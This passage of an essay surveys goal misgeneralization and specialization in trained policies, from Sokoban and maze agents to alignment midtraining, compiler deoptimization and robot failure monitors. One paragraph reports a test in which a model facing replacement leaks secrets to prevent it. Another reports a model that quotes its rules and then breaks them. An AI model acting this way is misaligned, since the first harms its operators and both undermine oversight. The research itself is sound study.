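In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested how far this ability extends in a similar agent. The network's final layers accept only boards of the size used in training, 10 by 10 including the outer walls. They replaced those layers with probes and a rule for combining the probes' outputs, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions and 38 of 203 that were larger in one, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted the original size. Some of the levels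 it solved had more than four boxes. In a test on long zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones.

How the same network builds its plans is the subject of a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels, which they call path channels, have a high value at a square if a box or the agent should move in a particular direction from there. The process works roughly as follows:

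1. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets.
2. Its filters extend these pieces a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Erasing the information the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers also made the filters 1.4 times stronger, which stabilized longer paths and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level.

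A learned planner is evidence that not every trained policy is a fixed routine, but it is compatible with specialization. The positions of walls and boxes varied between training levels, so the account predicts that the policy would keep them as dynamic inputs. The rules of the game never changed, and the filters encode how each move changes a position. If boxes started to slide two squares at each push, the network would presumably still plan for one. The goal of pushing boxes onto targets also stayed the same, and the network has no input for specifying a different destination.

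The penalty for moving fits the account even better. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but the values in the path channels do not fall as a path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths because the pieces of a shorter path tend to meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it take the longer one. The penalty therefore shaped the planner, as a fixed input shapes a residual program, without appearing in the path channels as a quantity.

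The agent had trained only with four boxes but could plan for six, which is further evidence that training does not turn every constant feature of the training environment into a fixed assumption. Because the network applies the same filters to every square, assuming four boxes would not have made it simpler. Someone who knew the network's design could have predicted this result.

It is less clear whether the planner is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network evaluates several plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that it does not. The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer because the path channels work somewhat like estimates of value. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, but this network seems to represent only part of one.

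### Absent, unused and partly used information

When a fact changes after training, information about its new value can be absent from a network, present but unused, or partly used. It is absent if nothing in the network's state varies with the fact. It is present but unused if the state varies with the fact but the agent's actions do not depend on that variation. It is partly used if the agent acts on it only in some situations, as the maze agent did with the position of the cheese.

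An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether its network lacks a piece of information or has it but does not use it. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Its network may not have registered the coin, or it may have registered it and not used it.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to reach a goal on a grid. Probes recovered a coarse map from the model's internal state, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions broadly agreed with this map. This agreement is weaker evidence of use than the edits to the Sokoban agent's memory, because information can match an agent's actions without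 causing them. The timing of a probe also matters, because the model's internal state shifted from information about positions towards information about the next action as it reasoned.

Editing the network is a better test of whether it uses a piece of information, but this test can miss information that the network does use. One probe in the 2024 Sokoban study predicted the agent's movements fairly well, but edits based on it redirected the agent in only 21% of cases, even when success in any of several directions counted. This made the information look mostly unused. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) edited the path channels directly and succeeded in 53% of cases. They explain that the probes had also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

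It is therefore hard to prove that a network has no trace of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a single system may contain several algorithms that lead it to cheese, and that its goal may not be completely encoded inside it, because the environment partly defines the goal.

Specialization predicts that a trained network will lack information about a fact if the fact had only one value in training and ignoring it made the policy simpler. Specialization allows for unused information but does not predict it. Two policies are still conditionally equivalent if one does extra calculations that never affect its actions. A good specializer would delete those calculations, but training may leave them in place.

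The theory covers partly used information only when the agent needed that information in some training situations. It can explain why the maze agent responds to the cheese's position within the block, but not how far outside the block it will keep responding.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Many systems are trained in several stages with different goals, and Brown and Young studied how earlier stages affect later behaviour. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach a different kind of object, using every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then further trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. In their main analysis, they compared the preferences of all 108 agents, using 100 test mazes for each pair of objects.

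Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. The agent trained only on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained only on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of all the features, perhaps because the walls were black too.

The 89.7% accuracy of the agents' object scores is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. It excludes pairs of objects where an agent chose each object about equally often.

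Agents trained on one goal and then on a second continued to value the features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the network's 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten hidden numbers that summarize an agent's preferences:

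1. Each object has a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape in the experiment. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0.
2. The agent has a list w of ten hidden numbers. The value it gives to an object is V = φ · Sw, where the matrix S sets how strongly training affects each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. If objects a and b are in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches a first is e^V(a) / (e^V(a) + e^V(b) + 1). The 1 allows for the possibility that it reaches neither.
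4. To simulate a training stage, the model adjusts w in small steps to increase P + τh(P). Here P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is ½. The number τ controls how far the simulated agent falls short of perfect reliability. The next stage starts from the w that the last one produced.
5. The researchers compare the model's predictions with the real agents' choices, then adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. All the agents share these 57 settings.

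If a stage has no distracting object and continues until w stops changing, the goal's value ends at 1/τ. For example, suppose 1/τ is 2, all features start at 0, and S treats them equally and independently. Training on red crosses then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, its value is already 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and diamond. This raises red to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5.

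The value of cross remains 1, so the agent now values a red cross at 2.5 and a red diamond at 2. It will tend to prefer its old goal to its current one. If the two stages were reversed, the agent would tend to prefer red diamonds.

In the real experiment, S treated features unequally. According to the fitted model, cross was by far the strongest, and red was stronger than diamond, which matches the preferences of the agent trained on red diamonds.

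Brown and Young compared the model with versions that ignored part of the training history. The table shows each model's prediction error, where 0 is perfect. For the second column, they fitted each model only to agents with one stage of training.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
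| Ignores every stage but the last | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing about the first stage clearly improves the predictions, but knowing the order of the stages helps much less on average. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so differences between random seeds may account for some of the apparent effects of history.

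These results count against applying the specialization account only to an agent's latest environment, which would be like using the model that ignores every stage but the last. We could instead treat all the stages as one large training environment and ask which facts were constant throughout. This is similar to using the model that ignores order, and in these experiments it would usually lose little accuracy.

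Training order matters more when successive goals share a feature. Brown and Young found that reversing the stages could then change an agent's final preferences considerably. The environments, and the facts that stay constant in them, are the same in either order. A researcher could therefore use Horswill's method to describe either resulting agent after training, but not to predict which order would produce which agent.

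## Making a fixed assumption vary again

If a cubing program has to compute fourth powers instead, a programmer can go back to the general power program and leave the exponent as an input. The designer of a trained policy often has no general program to go back to. The designer can instead vary the assumed fact during training, so that a policy that ignores it loses reward, or supply it during use, for example by writing the goal into a prompt.

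### How much variation is enough

Domain randomization is the standard way to vary facts in training. The designer writes a generator that produces many versions of the environment and sets how often each version occurs. For every update, the training algorithm draws a new batch of versions from the generator, runs the agent in them and adjusts the policy to raise its average return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how rare the variation can be before it stops ruling out the wrong goal. They classify levels by what happens to a policy that pursues a proxy goal:

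- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training there never counts against the proxy.
- In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal, where C is a constant.

In the maze game where the proxy goal is the top-left corner, a level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner or on the only route to it, because a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese either way. A level with the cheese down a side passage is usually distinguishing. If C is greater than 0, some levels fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy there loses some reward on the true goal, but no more than C.

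A policy that follows the proxy can pass ordinary training when the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance ε. The theorem also implies that if distinguishing levels make up a larger share β of the levels in use, some policy that passes training will pursue the proxy goal perfectly in use and fall more than βC short of the best true return. For example, if α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use.

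Minimax expected regret is a different training objective. It replaces the fixed distribution of levels with an adversary that chooses whichever distribution gives the current policy the most regret. The aim is to find the policy π that minimizes

the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true return in use, whatever α and β are.

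In the basic setting, the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one it is used on. A policy that always goes right in the corridor doesn't meet this bound, because the adversary can put every coin on the left. If the policy observes only part of the level, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.

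The adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing return. This matters because an adversary that minimized return could choose mazes with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores zero and training can't improve the policy. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

### Searching for distinguishing levels

Practical methods only approximate this adversary, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the policy's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. It can repeat a rare level many times, but only after the generator has produced it. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret.

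Estimating regret requires estimating the best possible return in a level. One version of each method used the highest return the agent had achieved there. Another computed the best return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most environments.

The researchers trained agents in their three maze games, varying the share of generated levels that were distinguishing from 0% to 10%, and then tested them on distinguishing levels. In the corner game, domain randomization had needed about 10%, but every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, the smallest of which was 0.001%. In most cases the adversaries selected distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

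The weaker regret-based methods still failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, because they did not find enough of them to change the policy. Regret-based training also failed when the generator produced none, because the researchers had designed the edits in the main experiments never to turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a separate experiment that allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

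The worst result was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the agent's own best score. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return by chance. Suppose an agent could open all three chests in time but has never opened more than two. When it opens two again, its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary drops the level even though the agent could still improve on it.

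Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the designer knows the proxy goal, which is an advantage over varying facts by hand. They do assume that the designer can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption can fail. For the engineer who labels code, code with an error too subtle to notice would be a distinguishing level, but the engineer would reward the wrong answer. A regret-maximizing adversary that found such code would train the system towards the proxy.

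### Networks that take the model as an input

The inference network that halved every measurement x failed when the prior mean changed from 0 to 5. A network that also took the prior mean m as an input could learn the rule (m + x)/2, which stays correct when m changes.

*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early network of this kind. The network takes an observation and a set of data that represents the model the observation came from. In one demonstration, it had to estimate a box's friction from the time the box took to slide down a slope. The answer depends on the slope. By the usual equations of motion, a box that slides 10 metres in 2.03 seconds has a friction coefficient of about 0.3 if the slope is 45 degrees, but almost zero if it is 30 degrees. The network received the times that other boxes, each with a different friction,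 had taken on the same slope, but not the slope's length or angle.

Wu and colleagues trained the network on 25 slopes, with lengths from 2 to 10 and angles from 20 to 60 degrees, and tested it on 304 slopes. Its mean squared error stayed below 0.001 for lengths up to 20 and angles from 20 to 70 degrees, somewhat beyond the training range. A standard network trained on a single slope did much worse on other slopes.

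A fact supplied as an input therefore still has to vary during training. If m had been 0 throughout training, the loss would not have constrained how the network used m, and a network with an input for the prior might have ignored that input. In another of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, the network had to sort points into two clusters whose positions differed from one data set to the next. Its error on new data sets fell from 21.2% after training on 10 data sets to 15.8% after 20 and 9.9% after 50.

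The sliding boxes also show that making one assumption vary can depend on another that stays fixed. The designer has made the slope a dynamic input, but the typical roughness of a box is still static. The network can infer the slope from a list of times only by relying on a fixed estimate of how rough boxes usually are. If someone tested a new slope with unusually smooth boxes, the network could infer a steeper slope from their short times and so misjudge the friction of the next box.

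### Goals in prompts

An agent built from a language model can read its goal from a prompt, so a user can change the goal without retraining the model. In terms of the general program plan(goal, layout, state), the goal is a dynamic input again.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how well this works. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and instructions to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. The CoinRun and maze agents could not have passed this test, because they had learned in training to head in one direction or towards one corner.

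The agent had more trouble with objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

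The harm was small: in the grids with two routes, the agent succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. They did not test this, but it fits a fixed assumption. In most stories and games that mention a key, someone needs it, so a model can learn "get the key" without learning to check for a door. The agent in Keys and Chests made a similar mistake after a very different kind of training.

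A prompt therefore makes one input dynamic and leaves the rest of what the model learned unchanged, including how it fills in whatever the prompt does not specify.

### Values that come from earlier documents

Experiments on midtraining show how much can depend on this unspecified part. Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text and later fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Between these stages, in midtraining, they train the model on more documents, often synthetic ones about how an AI system should behave.

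*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, trained two copies of a small language model on different documents. One set attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same taste to a preference for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

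The conversations fitted both values equally well, just as a coin that is always at the end of the level fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. The earlier documents determined which value the model learned. A user who saw only the prompts and the fine-tuning data could not predict the difference.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model in charge of a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. Midtraining on documents about why a model should accept replacement, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning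 data, however, this simpler method matched the midtraining result on the second model. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers added that these tests used models already trained to follow instructions, whereas the method is normally applied before that stage.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy received about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about AI systems that behave well, another received a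 similar amount about systems that behave badly, and the third received no such documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two copies with extra documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may simply make alignment more salient to the model. The study tested only one kind of document, so it does not show that the effects of midtraining in general fail to last.

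The type of later training may also matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a small model learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents. Training it to be helpful then weakened this value, while training it to write code preserved it. But OpenAI's model lost most of the effect of its documents after training that included a lot of code, so the type of training can't be the whole explanation.

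### How little it takes to override them

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly training on documents fixes a model's values. The models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter text, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit text.

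Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced how often the charter model followed the charter to 13%, and how often the profit model chose profit to 46%. The opposite motive now explained every fine-tuning example, while the original motive explained only 98% of them. The documents seem to have influenced the models mainly when the examples fit both motives equally well, and much less once the examples favoured one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a similar share of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, so a few exceptions can remove a fixed assumption or install one.

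Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the change. In conversation, the two charter models, with and without the 164 examples, described and endorsed the charter about equally often. Both still had the information, but one had largely stopped acting on it. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in another model after reinforcement learning. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose profit anyway.

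The documents also did little to make up for missing examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time after midtraining on the documents, compared with 19% after reading unrelated text. For a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed a dispatcher applying the two rules with general descriptions of the rules.

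### Policies that depend on a label

A policy can also depend on something the prompt states openly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models with such policies. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of simple multiple-choice science questions and taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 0.40 under both labels.

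The researchers next trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. It soon responded as Alice every time. On the same set of questions, its accuracy rose to 0.63 under label A and fell to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected a policy that did so under only one label.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system is a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

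π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …,

where x is the prompt, y is the response and the weights add up to 1. Each weight wᵢ is proportional to e^ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an adjustable score. Reinforcement learning changes the score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in training and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If several policies earn the maximum, the one that starts with the largest weight gains on the others. For example, suppose two policies always earn 1 and a third earns 0, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then R is 0.8, and the scores of the first two rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06.

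This second result applies to frozen assumptions. When all the training questions carry label A, a policy that answers under every label earns the same reward as one that answers only under label A. According to the formula, training would widen whatever lead one of them already had. In such a model, reward can therefore strengthen a dependence on the label rather than remove it. Earlier documents might influence later behaviour in a similar way, by setting the starting weights, but none of the midtraining studies tested this.

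Adding more labels did not solve the problem. In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero. In another version the labels were years. Each policy had a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused questions from later years. Training on questions from 2025 selected the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on questions from 2026 selected the one with the 2026 cutoff, but the model never answered a question from 2027.

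The researchers deliberately put these dependencies into the models, and none of their policies answered under every label, so the experiments do not show how often such policies arise naturally. The same pattern appeared in larger models and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. The results show that an incidental phrase can determine whether a model does a task, even when the prompt states the task clearly and the model is able to do it.

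### What a designer can vary

A designer has to suspect that the label matters before deciding to vary it. Nobody can list everything that stays constant in a training environment, and the remedies in this section differ mainly in how many of those constants the designer must identify. Domain randomization varies only what someone has built into the generator. A network with an extra input can respond only to the fact that the input describes. Regret-based training requires less foresight because it can find a harmful level without anyone naming the proxy goal, but it searches only the levels that its generator and edits can produce. If the cheese never moves in those levels, training cannot reveal that the agent ignores it.

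Designers can also search the training data for constants. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example they wrote was reasonable, but all the questions were unclear, so the model learned to ask without checking whether it needed to. It asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", much as Gopher did with "What's 6?".

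In response, the researchers built a tool to find such patterns before training. A language model lists features that recur in batches of examples, the tool merges the lists, and a model then counts how often each feature appears in a larger sample. One thing the tool found was that too many replies opened by validating the user's emotions. Filtering out those examples lowered the rate of such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20%. The researchers had suspected that the same habit led the model to confirm users' delusions, but the filtering did not change how often it did so.

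Some facts cannot vary before deployment. For example, a designer working in 2026 cannot collect real questions from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest keeping dates out of prompts as far as possible, so that a policy has less to depend on. This would help only if nothing else in the prompt reveals the year, and a question about current events usually does.

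## Detecting a failed assumption during use

If a designer can't vary a fact during training, the system can still check it during use. Compilers for languages such as Java and JavaScript do this. They specialize a program to facts that have been true so far, and go back to the general program when one of them turns out to be false.

### Guards and deoptimization

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. An interpreter first runs the program and records, for example, which types of value each addition receives. The compiler then translates the parts that run most often, assuming that the recorded pattern will continue.

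Yi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs*, give the example of a JavaScript function, add(a, b), that returns a + b. The plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, so the general code has to check the types first. The program calls the function 100,000 times with small integers, and the compiler produces a specialized version:

add(a, b) = deoptimize if a or b is not a small integer; otherwise the integer sum of a and b.

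The test at the start is a guard, which the cubing program lacked. When the program next calls the function with "Hello " and "world", the guard fails. The system then deoptimizes by reconstructing the state the interpreter would have been in, discarding the specialized code's state and letting the interpreter continue. The interpreter joins the two strings correctly.

Deoptimization began as an aid to debugging. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar (1992), in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization*, built it for the language Self so that programmers could inspect a running program as if the compiler had not optimized it. Java's HotSpot compiler later used the idea to undo optimizations based on guesses that had failed, according to Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*.

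Flückiger and colleagues also proved that several standard optimizations remain correct when they rely on such guesses. In their small language, each guess is an instruction that contains a condition, a place to resume in a less specialized version, and a recipe for restoring the variables there. One of their functions returns 0 if its input x is empty, and otherwise multiplies the length of x by 32. A version that assumes x is never empty needs only two lines:

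assume x is not empty; otherwise resume the general version with el = 32
return (length of x) × 32

The general version keeps 32 in a variable called el. The specialized version has no such variable, so the recipe has to supply it.

The proofs require that all versions of a function behave alike as far as an observer can tell, and that switching to the general version be safe even when the condition still holds. An overcautious guard therefore slows the program but never makes the answer wrong. Specialization can save a lot of work. In one JavaScript loop, assuming that all the numbers are integers cut each pass from 210 instructions to 13.

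If a guess holds with probability p, saves time G when it holds and costs extra time D when it fails, Yi and colleagues calculate that it is worth making when

p × G > (1 − p) × D.

If a failure loses 99 times as much as a success gains, for example, the guess has to be right more than 99% of the time to produce a net gain.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a computer-checked proof that its machine code never crashes, whatever program it runs. The proof does not cover whether the engine's results are correct. When a guard fails, the engine discards the specialized code, records the new type and recompiles the function once it has run often enough. By default, after eight failures the engine stops compiling the function and interprets it instead.

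Some instructions have no recorded types because the interpreter has never reached them. The compiler handles these without assuming a type, by generating code that always returns to the interpreter. A trained policy has no equivalent fallback, since it outputs an action in every situation, including those its training never covered.

Leaving out a guard can be dangerous. Ebner notes that one Chrome flaw that became known in 2021 was a missing deoptimization, which made the browser treat one type of data as another. Such confusion is a standard first step in attacks on browsers.

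### What a trained policy lacks

To use this method, a system needs a list of its assumptions, a quick test for each, and a general program to fall back on. A compiler has the list because it makes the assumptions itself, and it can write each guard as it removes the general code. Training a policy doesn't produce such a list, so someone has to work out the policy's assumptions afterwards, as with the robot Polly.

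A test is sometimes easy to write once someone knows the assumption. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the agent that followed an anti-expert could in principle have used its past rewards to tell that it was visiting the wrong places. A guard could have stopped it from following any partner after the first penalty, but the agent would then have needed another way to find the right order of visits.

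Some policies were derived from a general program, such as the planner that Karkus and colleagues' networks imitated. For others, a human expert might take the place of that program. Amortized inference comes closest to meeting all three requirements, because statisticians write down the model and the prior and can fall back on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) if they can compute the likelihood.

### Mismatch tests for amortized inference

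An amortized network can make large errors when real data differ from its training simulations. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for such differences. One part of the network reduces each data set to a few numbers, called summary statistics. An extra term in the training loss makes these numbers follow a standard normal distribution when the data come from the simulator. The test measures how far the summaries of real data are from those of simulated data. It raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a threshold that simulations rarely exceed when compared with one another.

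In one experiment, the network had to estimate the centre of a cloud of 100 points, a task for which two summary statistics were enough. With two, the test detected changes in the prior but missed changes in the spread of the points and contamination by another kind of noise. With four, it detected all of these. The test can't detect changes in information that the network discards, but in this case that information couldn't distort the estimates much either. The changes missed with two statistics did little harm to the estimates, while the same changes made the estimates worse with four.

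Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, combine a similar test with two fallbacks. For each data set:

1. The network produces its estimate. The researchers accept it if the data's summary statistics are no farther from the average than those of 95% of the simulations.
2. Otherwise, they reweight the network's samples of θ by p(x | θ) × p(θ) / q(θ | x), to correct for values that the network made too likely or too unlikely. They accept the result unless a few samples have so much weight that the correction is unreliable.
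3. If it is unreliable, they run MCMC, starting from the network's samples.

This resembles a compiler's guard with deoptimization. In both, a false alarm only takes extra time, so it is acceptable for the first test to flag 5% of ordinary data sets.

But the test checks whether the data look typical, which is not quite the same as checking the prior. The network that halves every measurement learned from a prior of N(0, 1) and simulated measurements with a variance of 2, so the first test would flag any measurement beyond about ±2.8. If the right prior changes to N(5, 1), the test flags a measurement of 6, but the two fallbacks still use the old prior and return the same outdated estimate of 3. Only a person who investigates the alarm can correct the estimate.

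A smaller change would usually go unnoticed. If the right prior became N(1, 1), every estimate would be 0.5 too low, but about 89% of measurements would still pass the test. Testing 50 measurements together would reveal the change, because their average would be about 1, five standard deviations from its old value of 0. Schmitt and colleagues can test data sets in groups. In a model of COVID-19 outbreaks, five data sets were enough to detect a mismatch almost every time.

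Another option is to make the network less sensitive to mismatch. Kühmichel and colleagues note that adding outliers to the training simulations makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

### Monitoring robot policies

A robot policy often has no explicit model to test, so a monitor may have to check the policy's behaviour. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor for policies that learn from human demonstrations. These policies repeatedly predict the next several actions, carry out the first few and predict again. Successive predictions overlap, so Sentinel can measure how much they differ. It adds up these differences over a run and raises an alarm if the total is higher than in 95% of successful practice runs.

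The researchers tested the consistency check on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with ordinary boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. With the unfamiliar boxes, the check caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of successful runs. Three other monitors, which measured how much the robots' observations differed from those in practice runs, flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successful ones.

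A policy can also fail without changing its plan, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check, from a video of the run and a description of the task, whether the robot is making progress. Together the two checks caught 93%. In trials with a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failed runs and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs.

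A policy that has misgeneralized its goal can make steady progress towards the wrong place, so a consistency check alone is likely to miss the failure. The vision-language model can do better because the task description states the goal separately. But the model detects a failure only after it has begun, whereas a compiler's guard runs before the code that depends on it. Sentinel also has no general program to fall back on, so it stops the robot.

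### Asking for help

An agent could also hand control to an expert instead of stopping. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another, which served as the expert, with the coin in random places. In 1,000 levels with moved coins, the first agent could have the expert choose its next action.

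The researchers first had the agent request help whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its performance, but it mostly requested help after reaching the wall at the end of the level, and rarely when it came to the coin. They then tried an anomaly detector, a network that learns what ordinary observations look like. This worked better than the first method, but no better than requesting help at random times. Random requests probably helped because some came before the agent had passed the coin.

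To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two networks on levels with moved coins to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The one that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when one wasn't. The other saw only the first agent's internal state and asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when one wasn't. It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

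Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the first agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the specialization account. Discarding information did little harm in the experiment with the cloud of points because the estimates barely depended on it, but in CoinRun the discarded information determined where the agent should go.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency was among the strongest. Networks trained directly on the test conditions made better decisions in 15 of the 19 environments when their inputs included the raw observations than when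 they used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

An agent can also learn to ask questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that rewarding AI agents for useful questions improved both their questions and their success on tasks. However, those agents were trained on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and an agent with a frozen assumption may not detect any ambiguity in its situation.

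### Unfamiliar inputs and broken assumptions

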